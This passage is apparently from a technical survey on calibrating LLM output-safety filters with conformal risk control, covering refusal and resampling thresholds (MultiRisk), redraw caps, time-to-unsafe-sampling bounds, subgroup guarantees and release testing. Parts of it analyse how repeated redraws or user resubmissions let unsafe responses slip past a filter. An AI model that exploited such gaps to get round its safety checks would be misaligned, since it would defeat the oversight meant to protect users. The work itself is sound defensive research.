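Trivia questions show the same pattern. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for bounding how often a set of sampled answers contains no correct one. In its test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, 4.9% of questions still had no acceptable answer after 5 draws, 3.4% after 10 and 2.4% after 20. If all the questions had been equally difficult, the share would have fallen from 4.9% after 5 draws to below one in 100,000 after 20.

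A provider can avoid assumptions about q by making K draws for every calibration prompt and recording which draw is the first to pass. It can then calculate the average number of draws and the failure rate for every cap up to K. If each redraw in the live system includes the earlier responses in the prompt, the calibration redraws must include them too.

### Calibrating when to stop

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate a rule that builds a set of responses:

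1. Draw a response from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to a response already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws. Otherwise, draw again.

The rule has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping. The response set should contain at least one acceptable response for, say, 90% of new prompts, with at most a 5% chance of drawing calibration data for which the chosen thresholds miss that target. Quach and colleagues choose the thresholds with Learn Then Test, applied to combinations of thresholds rather than single ones. They pick promising combinations using one part of the calibration data and test them in a fixed order on the rest. From those that pass, they choose the one that best balances small sets against few wasted draws.

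If every draw had the same known chance q of being acceptable, the system could make the same number of draws for every prompt and wouldn't need a confidence score. To leave at most a share ε of prompts without an acceptable response, it would make ln ε / ln(1 − q) draws, rounded up, which is four for q = 0.6 and ε = 5%. Because q is unknown and varies, the system instead uses the responses to determine when to stop.

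Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. Over 100 trials, the average miss rate stayed within the target. On the trivia questions, rules that used the model's own probabilities produced sets that were, averaged across targets, less than half the size of those from a fixed number of draws. On the two tasks with longer texts, a fixed number of draws produced sets of competitive size. With the duplicate check added, a fixed number of draws produced sets about as small as the other rules did, but still used more draws than necessary. Discarding a duplicate saves the user time but not computation, because a duplicate takes as much computation to generate as any other response.

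*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) calibrates the number of draws directly. For each possible number up to a cap, it counts the misses, which are calibration questions with no correct answer among that many draws. It uses each count to calculate an upper confidence limit on the true miss rate, then chooses the smallest number of draws for which the limit is within the target. With 1,000 calibration questions, a 5% target and 95% confidence, a number of draws qualifies if it has at most 38 misses, compared with 49 under an average guarantee like *MiRD*'s.

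If sampling up to the cap still misses too many questions, *SAFER* rejects that target. It makes this decision once, during calibration, for all questions together, and doesn't identify individual questions that the system should refuse.

A second stage removes answers the model seems uncertain about, using conformal risk control on the questions that have a correct answer among their draws. If the first stage misses at most a share α of questions, and the filter removes every correct answer for at most a share β of the rest, the combined miss rate is at most α + β − αβ. With both limits at 5%, this bound is 9.75%. Five open models tested on TriviaQA with these limits had miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9%. With a 10% limit for the filter, the average set for one Llama model shrank from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

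Whether a target is achievable depends heavily on the definition of a correct answer. In *MiRD*'s tests with the Llama model, Hu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer. When they raised the required similarity from 0.5 to 0.7, the miss rate after 20 draws rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. A 5% target would therefore be easy to meet with 20 draws at the lower threshold but not achievable at the higher one.

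*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) decides how many answers to draw for each question separately. Its rule tracks the lead of the most common answer over the second most common. It stops early if the lead is clear and refuses if the remaining draws are unlikely to make it clear. On a set of school maths problems, the rule used 22.3% fewer draws than a fixed eight per question, but declined to answer 18.8% of the questions. The tested version has no proven error bound, and the rule targets the most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

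*Conformal Language Modeling* and *SAFER* both aim for correct answers. A provider could redefine "acceptable" as "safe and different from what the user has seen", but a guarantee of at least one acceptable response is too weak for safety, because a set with one safe response and four unsafe ones would satisfy it. *Conformal Language Modeling* also calibrates a rule for selecting individual sentences, which limits the chance that any selected sentence is wrong. This form of guarantee is more suitable because a provider could use it to limit the chance that any response in the set is unsafe. Reviewers would have to label several responses for each calibration prompt.

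### Redrawing after a safety failure

When the safety filter blocks a response, a system could also redraw instead of refusing. Each redraw is another chance for an unsafe response to get through. Suppose 90% of the draws for a certain prompt are unsafe, and the filter misses 5% of unsafe draws and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. With a single draw, the user sees an unsafe response 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the time and a safe one 0.1 × 0.99 = 9.9% of the time. If the system redraws until something passes, the user always gets a response, and it is unsafe with probability 4.5 / (4.5 + 9.9), or 31%.

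| Maximum draws | Chance of showing an unsafe response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 8.4% |
| 3 | 11.6% |
| 5 | 16.9% |
| 10 | 24.6% |
| No cap | 31% |

For this prompt, the harm rate among shown responses is 31% at every cap. The overall harm rate rises because redrawing replaces refusals with shown responses. For an ordinary prompt with 1% unsafe draws, the same filter shows an unsafe response about 0.05% of the time, whether the system draws once or redraws until a response passes.

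A blocked response is evidence that the prompt is dangerous. Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous and the rest are ordinary. After one block, the chance that the prompt is dangerous rises from 1% to 31%, and after two it rises to 95%. A retry after one block shows the user an unsafe response 1.4% of the time, about 15 times the rate for a first draw. If we assign a loss of 50 units to an unsafe response, 1 to a refusal and 0.2 to a resample, retrying has an average loss of about 1.2 units, including the refusals that follow a second block, compared with 1 for refusing at once.

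A high unsafety score should therefore end the attempt, as in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, or lead to at most one retry. A retry is easier to justify if the filter often blocks harmless responses, because a block is then weaker evidence about the prompt.

Redrawing for diversity is less risky, because the first response has already passed the safety check. In the same mix of prompts, the system shows an unsafe response about 0.06% of the time if the replacement must also pass the check, and 1.1% of the time if the replacement is unchecked. These figures assume that the instruction to vary the response doesn't itself make harm more likely, which the provider can test by labelling some replacements.

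A cap on the system's own draws doesn't stop users from resubmitting a prompt. Someone who sends the dangerous prompt ten times has a 37% chance of seeing at least one unsafe response, even if the system draws only once each time. The provider would have to count attempts across a conversation or an account to limit this risk.

### Predicting the first unsafe draw

The provider could set a lower cap for riskier prompts if it could identify them in advance. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many draws a given prompt takes to produce an unsafe response. If draws are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the first k are all safe with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the first unsafe response takes 1/p draws on average. At p = 1%, ten draws are all safe about 90% of the time.

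Most prompts produce no unsafe response within a practical number of draws. Treating all of them as safe would understate the risk. Davidov and colleagues therefore use survival analysis, which can account for patients who are still alive when a clinical trial ends. They train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, how many draws will pass before an unsafe response. They then calibrate its predictions to give a lower bound on that number that should hold for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%.

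The calibration method gives each held-out prompt a limited number of draws. A prompt can test a predicted bound only if its limit is at least as high as the bound. The method weights each such prompt by one divided by its chance of receiving enough draws, much as a provider weights labels after oversampling high scores. The limits may depend on the prompt but not on the responses seen so far, because that would bias the estimate. The draws for one prompt needn't be independent, so the method also covers regenerated answers that depend on earlier ones.

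After calibration, computing the bound for a prompt takes one call to the prediction model and no extra draws. A provider could allow several redraws for prompts with a high bound and none for prompts with a low one. Davidov and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 on prompts selected to study toxic output, and report that it gave more informative bounds and more reliable risk estimates than simpler methods.

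The proven guarantee is much looser than 90%. With n calibration prompts, a largest weight of γ and a failure allowance of δ, the share of prompts for which the bound holds can fall short by up to

- √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n).

With 1,000 prompts, a 10% allowance and the smallest possible weight, γ = 1, the theorem's guarantee drops by 12.7 percentage points, from 90% to about 77%. The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, so if 3% of prompts are dangerous, the bound could be too high for every one of them and still hold for 90% overall. The prediction can help decide how many redraws to allow, but the system still has to check each response before showing it.

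## Setting both thresholds together

Only responses that pass the safety check reach the diversity check, so a provider can't count resamples until it knows which responses it will refuse. Joshi and colleagues therefore set the refusal threshold first, then the resampling threshold. Their procedure, MultiRisk, guarantees that each of the two intervention budgets is met on average.

### The problem for two scores

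Let R = −D, the diversity score with its sign reversed, be the repetition score, and let ρ = −λ₂ be its threshold. The system resamples when R > ρ, so a lower ρ means more resampling. Let β₁ and β₂ be the budgets for refusals and resamples, and let V be the cost of returning a response unchanged, for example because it is harmful or unhelpful. Write I(…) for a quantity that is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The provider chooses λ₁ and ρ to minimise the average of

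- V × I(U ≤ λ₁ and R ≤ ρ),

while meeting two constraints:

- the average of C₁ × I(U > λ₁) is at most β₁;
- the average of C₂ × I(U ≤ λ₁ and R > ρ) is at most β₂.

The best choice is the lowest λ₁ that meets the refusal budget, combined with the lowest ρ that meets the resampling budget at that λ₁. Any other pair that meets both budgets has a λ₁ at least as high. Lowering its λ₁ to the best value would send fewer responses to the diversity check, so its ρ would still meet the resampling budget and must be at least as high as the best ρ. Higher thresholds return more responses unchanged, and each of these adds a cost of zero or more, so no other pair has a lower cost.

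This argument uses only the fact that V is never negative. V does not enter the calculation of the thresholds, so they would be the same whether V measured harm, unhelpfulness or spelling mistakes.

The method therefore refuses as much as its budget allows. With a refusal budget of 20% in the running example, it would refuse 199 of the 999 responses, and at least 169 of those would be harmless because only 30 responses are unsafe. Under Chow's rule, the system would not refuse responses whose chance of harm is below C/H. The two differ because the MultiRisk objective does not reward useful answers. If it did, V would be negative for helpful, harmless responses, and the best thresholds might leave part of the budget unused.

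The method also doesn't bound harm. With the better of the two earlier unsafety scores, 49 refusals leave six unsafe first draws. A score that ranks responses at random would leave 28 or 29, yet both systems meet both budgets. The provider can't simply add harm as a third constraint, because harm rises with λ₁, whereas the argument above relies on refusal costs falling as λ₁ rises.

### The two algorithms

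The simpler version, MultiRisk-Base, sets the thresholds in this order, using averages over the calibration data. It sets λ₁ to the lowest value at which the observed refusal cost is at most β₁, then ρ to the lowest value at which the observed resampling cost is at most β₂.

The full version adds the worst-case term from conformal risk control and a second safeguard for the resampling threshold. For two scores, it works as follows:

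1. Find the lowest λ₁ at which (total calibration refusal cost + highest possible refusal cost) / (n + 1) is at most β₁. The live system uses this threshold.
2. Repeat the calculation with β₁ reduced by δ₁ = (highest refusal cost − lowest refusal cost) / (n + 1). This gives either the same threshold or a slightly higher one, which serves only for the next step.
3. At the threshold from step 2, find the lowest ρ at which (total calibration resampling cost + highest possible resampling cost) / (n + 1) is at most β₂.

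In the running example, step 1 allows 49 refusals. Every refusal counts as 1 unit, so δ₁ is zero and step 2 changes nothing. Step 3 requires 0.2 × (resamples + 1) / 1,000 to be at most 0.03, which allows 149 resamples. The provider sorts the 950 responses that passed the safety check by diversity and sets λ₂ at the 150th lowest score. The system resamples the 149 responses that score lower and returns the other 801 unchanged. The base version gives the same thresholds, because 5% of 999 is 49.95 and 15% is 149.85.

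If the provider had instead set λ₂ from all 999 responses, about seven of the 149 least varied would probably have been refusals already. The system would then have resampled only about 142 times and left part of the budget unused.

The correction δ₁ matters only when refusals differ in cost. If costs range from 0.5 to 1 unit, δ₁ is 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. The total cost of the calibration refusals in step 2 may then be 0.5 units lower, so the raised threshold lets through at most one more response, which uses one resample if it is repetitive. In the toxicologist example, where the costs are 5 units and 1 unit, δ₁ is 0.004 and the raised threshold lets through at most four more responses.

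When there are three or more scores, the algorithm computes several raised copies of each early threshold for use in later steps. A provider can add a new check at the end of the list without changing the thresholds it has already set.

### Why the resampling budget holds

The guarantee for refusals is the standard conformal risk control guarantee, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proved for monotone losses. Resampling needs a further argument because the provider chose λ₁ without seeing the new request. That choice doesn't treat all n + 1 requests alike, and exchangeability makes the new request equally likely to be any of them only for rules that do.

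Joshi and colleagues get around this with thresholds that exist only in the proof:

1. Imagine a refusal threshold calculated from all n + 1 requests under the reduced budget, β₁ − δ₁. It treats every request alike, and it should be at least as high as the live λ₁.
2. At that threshold, imagine the lowest ρ that keeps the average resampling cost of all n + 1 requests within β₂. By exchangeability, the new request's expected resampling cost is also within β₂.
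3. Now return to the live thresholds. The live λ₁ is no higher than the imagined one, so no more responses reach the diversity check. The live ρ is no lower than the imagined one, so the system resamples no more of them. Neither change can increase the cost.

Step 1 has a gap as printed. Its δ₁ must cover the difference between the worst-case charge for the new request and that request's actual cost. Joshi and colleagues bound this difference by the highest refusal cost minus the lowest, but a request that the system doesn't refuse costs nothing, so the difference can be as large as the highest cost. In the running example, their bound makes δ₁ zero. A rule set using all 1,000 requests would allow 50 refusals, while the live rule allows 49 among the 999 calibration requests. If the system doesn't refuse the new request, the imagined threshold is lower than the live one, and step 3 fails.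 A provider can close the gap by entering zero as the lowest cost, as Joshi and colleagues did in their experiment. In the running example, this makes δ₁ 0.001.

The guarantee also holds without this change, and the argument is shorter. Only a request that passes the safety check can lead to a resample. If the new request passes, it adds no refusal, so the live λ₁ is also the threshold that leaves 49 refusals among all 1,000 requests. That threshold depends on all 1,000 requests in the same way, so the reasoning in step 2 applies to it, and the chance of a resample is at most 150/1,000. The same argument works when costs vary, and it can be repeated for each later check. For these budgets, the worst-case terms are enough for the guarantee, and the raised thresholds add extra margin.

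### How much of each budget the system uses

A method could meet every budget by never intervening, so Joshi and colleagues also prove that MultiRisk uses nearly all of each budget. The unused part is at most a constant divided by n + 1, and the constant is larger for each successive check. For three checks with costs between 0.5 and 1, the maximum unused parts are 0.0015, 0.0055 and 0.0175 at n = 999.

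However, the theorem as printed relies on a condition that can't hold for two or more checks. Every request's cost must exceed each budget when all thresholds are at their lowest permitted values. To exceed the refusal budget, a request must have an unsafety score above the lowest λ₁. To exceed the resampling budget, it must reach the diversity check, which requires a score at or below that same λ₁, so no request can exceed both.

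The flaw looks repairable, because the proof seems to need only that the average cost exceeds the budget, not that every request's cost does. This condition is easy to meet, since resampling all 950 responses that pass the safety check would cost about 0.19 units per request, over six times the budget. For fixed costs, the provider can also calculate the shortfall directly. If it left out each of 1,000 requests in turn and calibrated on the other 999, the system would resample either 149 or 150 of the requests left out, assuming no tied scores. The chance of a resample is therefore between 14.9% and 15%.

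A similar problem affects another theorem, which compares the objective with the best value achievable when the true distribution of requests is known. The theorem assumes that raising one threshold increases the share of responses passing both checks at some minimum rate, however low the other threshold is. This is impossible when the other threshold is so low that almost no responses pass. It would be more plausible to assume this only near the best thresholds. Neither problem affects the guarantee that interventions stay within budget.

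### When the worst-case term matters

The two versions of the algorithm differ most when the calibration set is small and a few requests have very high costs. Joshi and colleagues simulated such a case with 20 calibration requests and two scores that also served as the costs. Each score was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, except that the first was 4.6 with probability 5.5% and the second was 90 with probability 1%. The table gives the average cost over 5,000 calibration sets.

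| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Base version | 0.243 | 0.665 |
| Full version | 0.085 | 0 |

About 82% of such calibration sets contain no request with a second score of 90. The base version then sets the second threshold somewhere between 0 and 1, and a new request with a second score of 90 exceeds the budget. Such requests make up only 1% of traffic, but intervening on all of them would use 0.9 units per request on average.

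The full version adds 90/21, or about 4.3 units, for the unseen request. That is far above the budget, so the system never intervenes on the second score. It would need at least 391 calibration requests before it could intervene. A provider with fewer would meet its budget with a check that does nothing, and might do better to cap the loss it assigns to any single intervention.

Joshi and colleagues recommend either version when the calibration set is large relative to the costs, and the full version when the set is small and the budgets must hold. In the running example, the full version has no drawback for the provider, so there is no reason to use the other.

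### A test with three reasons to refuse

Joshi and colleagues also tested MultiRisk on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model, to questions from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over 10 random splits. The guard model Llama Guard 3 supplied two scores, one for violent crime, weapons and self-harm, and one for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score was perplexity, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words it wrote. If any of the three scores exceeded its threshold, they replaced the answer with the same short refusal.

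Joshi and colleagues measured costs with a reward model trained to predict how helpful people find an answer. The cost of an intervention was the unhelpfulness of the refusal message, and the objective was the unhelpfulness of the answers returned unchanged. They varied one budget at a time, from 10% to 50% of the highest cost seen in calibration. Measured costs stayed close to the budgets across a wide range, and the two versions behaved almost identically.

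These results support the claim about intervention budgets, but the theory requires an upper limit on costs that is known in advance. The experiment instead used the highest cost in the calibration data, which a new question can exceed. A provider that sets its own fixed costs doesn't have this problem.

MultiRisk also achieved a lower objective than Learn Then Test, but the comparison favoured MultiRisk. Joshi and colleagues converted Learn Then Test's high-probability guarantee into an average one by assuming that every failure causes the maximum loss, and reduced its budgets accordingly. With a 5% allowance for failure, for instance, a budget of 10% of the maximum loss would fall to (10% − 5%)/0.95, or about 5.3%. They also used the conservative Bonferroni correction instead of testing in a fixed order.

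The objective rewards refusing. Joshi and colleagues shifted the penalties so that the most helpful answer in the calibration set had a penalty of zero and less helpful answers had higher ones. Refusals count against the budgets but not in the objective, so a system that refused every question would score zero, the best possible score. Lower thresholds improve this score whether or not the answers they block are harmful. A better comparison would give both methods the same number of refusals and count the unsafe answers that remain.

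This experiment didn't test resampling for diversity, because every intervention was a refusal. Testing it would have required a different decoding method. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a second draw from the same prompt would have repeated the first.

### Screening the replacement

MultiRisk does not check replacements, so they can add harm. If 3% of the 149 replacements in the running example were unsafe, they would add four or five unsafe responses to the six that get past a good score.

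Screening the replacements reduces this harm but pushes refusals over budget. If the system refuses 5% of replacements because their unsafety scores are too high, that adds about seven refusals to the original 49, raising refusals from 4.9% to 5.6% of requests.

A provider can avoid the extra refusals by returning the original response when the replacement fails, since the original passed the safety check. But the replacement's failure makes it more likely that the original is unsafe too. In the earlier mix of ordinary and dangerous prompts, an original that passes has about a 2% chance of being unsafe if its replacement fails. With C = 1 and H = 50, this is almost exactly the threshold under Chow's rule, so a provider with a larger share of dangerous prompts should refuse.

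If it does refuse, the order that made MultiRisk simple no longer works. A stricter diversity threshold leads to more replacements, some of which end in refusals, so the number of refusals now depends on both thresholds. No single pair of thresholds is lowest in both anymore. With a budget of 49 refusals, the provider could refuse 49 first draws and never resample. Or it could refuse about 42 first draws and make 149 replacements, of which about six would be refused if they scored like first draws. The choice depends on how much the provider values safety and variety.

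### Calibrating the whole loop

The repair is to calibrate on what finally happens to each request instead of on the first draw alone. The provider can do this with recorded draws:

1. For each calibration prompt, draw as many responses as the highest cap under consideration, using the same redraw instructions as the live system.
2. Score every draw for safety and diversity.
3. For each candidate combination of λ₁, λ₂ and cap, apply the live system's rules to the recorded draws. Note how many draws the system would make and whether it would refuse or show a response.
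4. Label the responses that any candidate would show, and test each candidate against every budget.

One set of draws can serve all candidate threshold pairs as long as the redraw instructions depend only on the prompt and the earlier responses. If the instructions change with the thresholds, each version of the instructions needs its own draws. With a cap of one replacement, reviewers only need to label second draws for prompts where at least one candidate pair would lead the system to draw a replacement and show it.

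Learn Then Test suits this design because it doesn't require risks to change in only one direction as a threshold gets stricter. This matters most for harm, because a stricter diversity threshold might replace an unsafe response with a safe one for one prompt and do the opposite for another, so the harm rate can go up or down.

Each candidate must pass a separate test for each budget, but the provider doesn't have to divide the failure allowance among the tests. With a 10% allowance, a candidate that exceeds a budget has at most a 10% chance of passing that budget's test, and so at most a 10% chance of passing them all. The candidate's overall p-value is therefore the largest of its individual p-values.

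Suppose the provider raises its refusal budget to 10% of requests, keeps the 15% limit on replacements and adds a 1% limit on the overall harm rate. The system makes at most one replacement. It refuses if the replacement's unsafety score is too high, and otherwise shows the replacement even if it is still repetitive. The table lists three candidates in an order fixed beforehand, with invented results on the 999 prompts.

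| Candidate | All refusals | Replacements drawn | Unsafe responses shown | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 100 | 4 | 0.03 |
| B | 85 | 130 | 5 | 0.07 |
| C | 88 | 145 | 5 | 0.35 |

The provider certifies A and B and stops at C. C is within every limit on the calibration data, but its 145 replacements are too close to the limit of about 150 to rule out a true rate above 15%. It also narrowly fails the refusal test, with a p-value of 0.11. The provider can deploy either A or B, and may choose B because it replaces more of the repetitive responses.

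The stronger guarantee allows fewer interventions. Under the original budgets of 5% and 15%, the tests would allow 40 refusals and about 134 replacements, compared with 49 and 149 under MultiRisk. But the provider has screened every response it shows, and the certificate covers all three limits.

A provider could instead certify each stage separately. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses the problem that, in systems that pass queries between models, a guarantee for one stage doesn't show how much that stage contributes to errors over all queries. In this loop, the overall harm rate is the share of all requests where the user is shown an unsafe first draw plus the share where the user is shown an unsafe replacement. The provider could limit these shares to 0.7% and 0.3%.

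Splitting the limit makes it much harder to meet. If each part also gets half of the 10% allowance, the 999 prompts can include only two unsafe first draws and no unsafe replacements, while testing the complete loop allows five unsafe responses in total. Separate certificates are more useful when different teams run the stages, or when one stage changes often and the provider doesn't want to recalibrate the other.

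### Searching many combinations

A realistic search has many more than three candidates, which makes them harder to put in order. Twenty refusal thresholds, 20 diversity thresholds and three caps make 1,200 combinations. If the provider split a 10% allowance equally among them, certifying a 1% overall harm rate would take at least 935 requests with no unsafe response shown, compared with 230 for a single combination.

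*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) narrows the search by splitting the calibration data in two. The provider uses one part to find and rank the threshold pairs that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other pair improves one measure without worsening another. The provider then tests those pairs in ranked order on the other part. In the example of 49 refusals, the pair that never resamples and the pair that makes 149 replacements could both be Pareto optimal. The provider would not test a pair with more refusals, more replacements and more harm than some alternative.

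The method can also optimise measures that have no limit, such as the amount of computation at run time, while certifying that the others stay within their limits. This suits a provider that has firm limits on harm and refusals but only wants to keep computation as low as possible.

This leaves fewer prompts for testing. If the provider splits the 999 prompts in half, a 1% harm limit with a 10% allowance permits only one unsafe response among about 500, compared with five among 999. However, the part used for ordering doesn't need careful labels, because a poor order may end the search early but doesn't invalidate the certificate. The provider can therefore use a guard model's labels for the ordering and save its reviewers for the tests.

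*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) extends conformal risk control to a different sequence of thresholds. An object detector first applies a confidence threshold to select which detections to keep. Two further parameters, which depend on that selection, control the predictions of each object's location and class. The method sets the confidence threshold slightly more conservatively to allow for these two later parameters.

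This resembles the way MultiRisk prepares for later checks, but the losses behave differently. In the object detector, moving the confidence parameter in the safe direction reduces the later losses or leaves them unchanged. With refusals and resamples, raising λ₁ to reduce refusals sends more responses to the diversity check, which can increase resamples. Sequential risk control is therefore a poor fit for the two intervention budgets. It would better suit two consecutive safety filters, such as one for prompts and one for responses, because tightening either can only reduce the number of unsafe first draws shown.

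Average guarantees for a general search are still too loose for strict harm limits. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that, with m candidate settings and n calibration examples, the expected loss can exceed its target by an amount of order

- √(log m / n).

For 1,200 combinations and 999 prompts, this expression is about 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points, before any constant. Reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point would take about seven million prompts. If small changes in a threshold cause only small changes in loss, the bound improves because it no longer depends on the original number of settings.

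The stability approach of Angelopoulos also covers several parameters, so it could in principle apply to both thresholds and the cap. The provider would have to show that removing one calibration prompt barely changes the loss of the chosen combination. This is doubtful when the search can jump between very different combinations with nearly equal results, such as one that never resamples and one that resamples often.

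## Testing the thresholds and keeping them valid

Thresholds can fail for reasons that no certificate covers, such as a bug in the scoring code or calibration data from the wrong week. The provider should therefore test the finished system on new requests before release. After release, it has to notice when live traffic stops resembling the calibration data.

### The test before release

The provider first freezes the model, its prompt, the scorers, the thresholds and the cap on draws. It then runs the system on requests that were not used to build it, and reviewers label every response the system would show. Suppose the provider chose candidate B, whose limits were 10% for refusals, 15% for replacements and 1% for the overall harm rate. The table gives invented results for 2,000 new requests.

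| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 168 of 2,000 | 8.4% | 7.2% to 9.7% |
| Resample rate | 262 of 2,000 | 13.1% | 11.7% to 14.7% |
| Overall harm rate | 10 of 2,000 | 0.50% | 0.24% to 0.92% |
| Harm rate among shown responses | 10 of 1,832 | 0.55% | 0.26% to 1.00% |
| Draws per request | 2,262 for 2,000 | 1.13 | 1.12 to 1.15 |

The system passes because all three limits lie above the corresponding intervals. These intervals treat requests as independent. If some users sent dozens of requests each, the provider can instead use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing users at random from the test data, each with all their requests, and measuring how much the results vary. Messoudi and Mansar also report bootstrap intervals for their frozen thresholds.

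A threshold with only an average guarantee can miss its budget in this test even if nothing has gone wrong. With the running example's original 5% refusal budget, the true refusal rate varies with the random draw of the calibration set, and testing on 2,000 requests adds more noise. Together, these put the measured rate between about 3.4% and 6.7% in 95% of cases. A result of 5.8% would therefore not indicate a bug, but it would suggest that this particular threshold is too low. The provider should decide before the test which results would make it recalibrate.

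If the system fails the test, the provider can change a threshold, but it needs new requests for the next test. Suppose it tries ten versions, each with a true overall harm rate of 0.8%, or an average of 16 unsafe responses in 2,000 requests. If the ten results were independent, the best version would show only about 10, or 0.5%, despite being no safer than the others. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in choosing the most ambitious model that still looks safe, because the choice favours estimates that understate the risk. The provider can add the used test requests to its calibration set, where methods such as Learn Then Test account for the search over thresholds.

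### When the average hides a group

Suppose the overall refusal rate is exactly 5%, but it is 3% for nine tenths of requests and 23% for the rest, which are in a language the scorer handles badly:

- 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%.

The system meets its refusal budget and the average guarantee holds, but it refuses requests in the smaller group far more often. Of 2,000 requests, it refuses 54 of the 1,800 in the larger group (3%) and 46 of the 200 in the smaller group (23%).

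The smaller group might send more dangerous requests, so reviewers need to label the withheld responses to tell whether the filter is at fault. Suppose they find that 10 of the group's 200 responses were unsafe and that the system refused 8 of them. Its other 38 refusals were then among the 190 harmless responses, a rate of 20%. If the system refused 24 of the 1,750 harmless responses in the larger group, the rate there is 1.4%, so the filter blocks harmless responses in the smaller group about 15 times as often.

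A release test should measure refusal and harm rates by topic, by language and by user group, such as students or new accounts. The provider should list the groups in advance. With 40 groups, about two of the 95% confidence intervals will miss the true rate by chance, so the provider should check any surprising result on further requests. It also needs enough data from each group. Even with 200 requests, a 23% refusal rate has an interval of about 17% to 29%.

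### Separate thresholds for groups

The direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately. If the running example's 999 calibration requests include 100 from the smaller group, conformal risk control allows only four refusals among those 100. The group's true refusal rate then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, three times that for the full set. With fewer than 39 requests from a group, the rule allows no refusals.

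Harm limits need far more data. Guaranteeing a 0.5% limit on average requires at least 199 labelled requests from each group, with no unsafe response shown for any of them. Certifying a 1% limit takes 230 error-free cases per group if the provider accepts a 10% chance that the certificate is wrong. If the provider has ten groups and wants that 10% to cover all ten certificates together, it has to divide it among them, which raises the minimum to 459 cases per group.

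Giving every group the same refusal rate lets more harm through when one group actually sends more harmful requests. It is usually better to correct the scorer so that a score of 2% means the same chance of harm in every language. Chow's rule can then apply one cutoff to everyone.

Separate calibration also requires groups that don't overlap, whereas a request can be both in Portuguese and about medicine. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by giving each group an adjustment and adding up the adjustments that apply to a request. They fit these adjustments jointly, with the new request included in the calculation. Applied to refusals, the unrandomised version keeps each group's rate within the budget, and the rate falls short of the budget by at most

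- number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of requests).

With ten groups, 999 calibration requests and a group that makes up a tenth of traffic, the bound on how far the refusal rate can fall below the budget is 10 percentage points, so a 5% budget could go entirely unused. With 9,999 requests, the bound is 1 point, and the refusal rate lies between 4% and 5%.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that depend on labels as well as inputs. A provider could use this to limit the refusal rate among harmless responses in each language, which is closer to what users care about than the total refusal rate. The paper's main algorithm gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, and a second gives one that holds on average.

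The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues holds only on average. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a version that holds with high probability for all groups at once. In the simplest form of this bound, which the paper later sharpens, the error term is multiplied by 4 and divided by the group's share of the traffic. For a group with a tenth of the traffic, an error of 1 percentage point becomes 40 points.

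### Why no method covers each single prompt

Users might reasonably want a limit on the risk for their own prompt, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why a method can't provide this without further assumptions. Most prompts arrive only once, so the calibration set contains no labelled responses to the same prompt. Data on other prompts can't rule out that this one behaves differently, and a method that must be right for every possible distribution has to allow for that. The paper studies methods that predict a range for an unknown number, and shows that the range would have to be infinitely wide on average. A harm filter would similarly have to refuse nearly everything.

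Promising a limit for every group above a certain size, without naming the groups, is almost as hard. One crude approach is to make the overall limit much stricter. If the overall harm rate is at most 0.1%, no group with at least a tenth of the traffic can have a rate above 1%, because its unsafe responses alone would push the overall rate above 0.1%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction ranges, this approach is essentially the best possible.

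Progress therefore depends on assumptions, such as that similar prompts carry similar risks, which would let the provider learn about a new prompt from similar ones. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes another approach, which assumes that the scores come from a mixture of distributions. A provider can't verify such assumptions for every prompt, so naming the groups that matter most is more dependable.

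### What makes calibration data out of date

All the guarantees, including the one that Joshi and colleagues prove for several thresholds, assume that calibration requests and future requests are exchangeable. The most obvious threat to this assumption is new kinds of traffic, which may arrive when a provider starts selling to schools or a news event prompts thousands of questions about a poison.

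The provider's own changes matter just as much. A new model or system prompt changes the responses even if the requests stay the same. A new version of the scorer changes what each score means, so a threshold of 0.70 can suddenly become much stricter or more lenient. The provider knows in advance when each change will happen and can recalibrate first.

The filter can also change the traffic, because some users reword a request after a refusal. Suppose the system refuses 50 of 1,000 first attempts, 30 of those users try again, and it refuses 12 of the new attempts. The refusal rate rises from 5.0% to 6.0% (62/1,030), although the system treats first attempts as before. Measuring refusals per conversation as well as per request separates the effect of retries from a change in how the system treats first attempts. Calibration data that the provider collected before installing the filter contain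 no such retries, so a guarantee based on those data does not cover users who adapt to the filter.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists such feedback loops among the common reasons a one-time calibration fails. It also cites an argument that a useful model ought to change the world around it, in which case some shift is a sign that the system works.

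### Reweighting for a known shift

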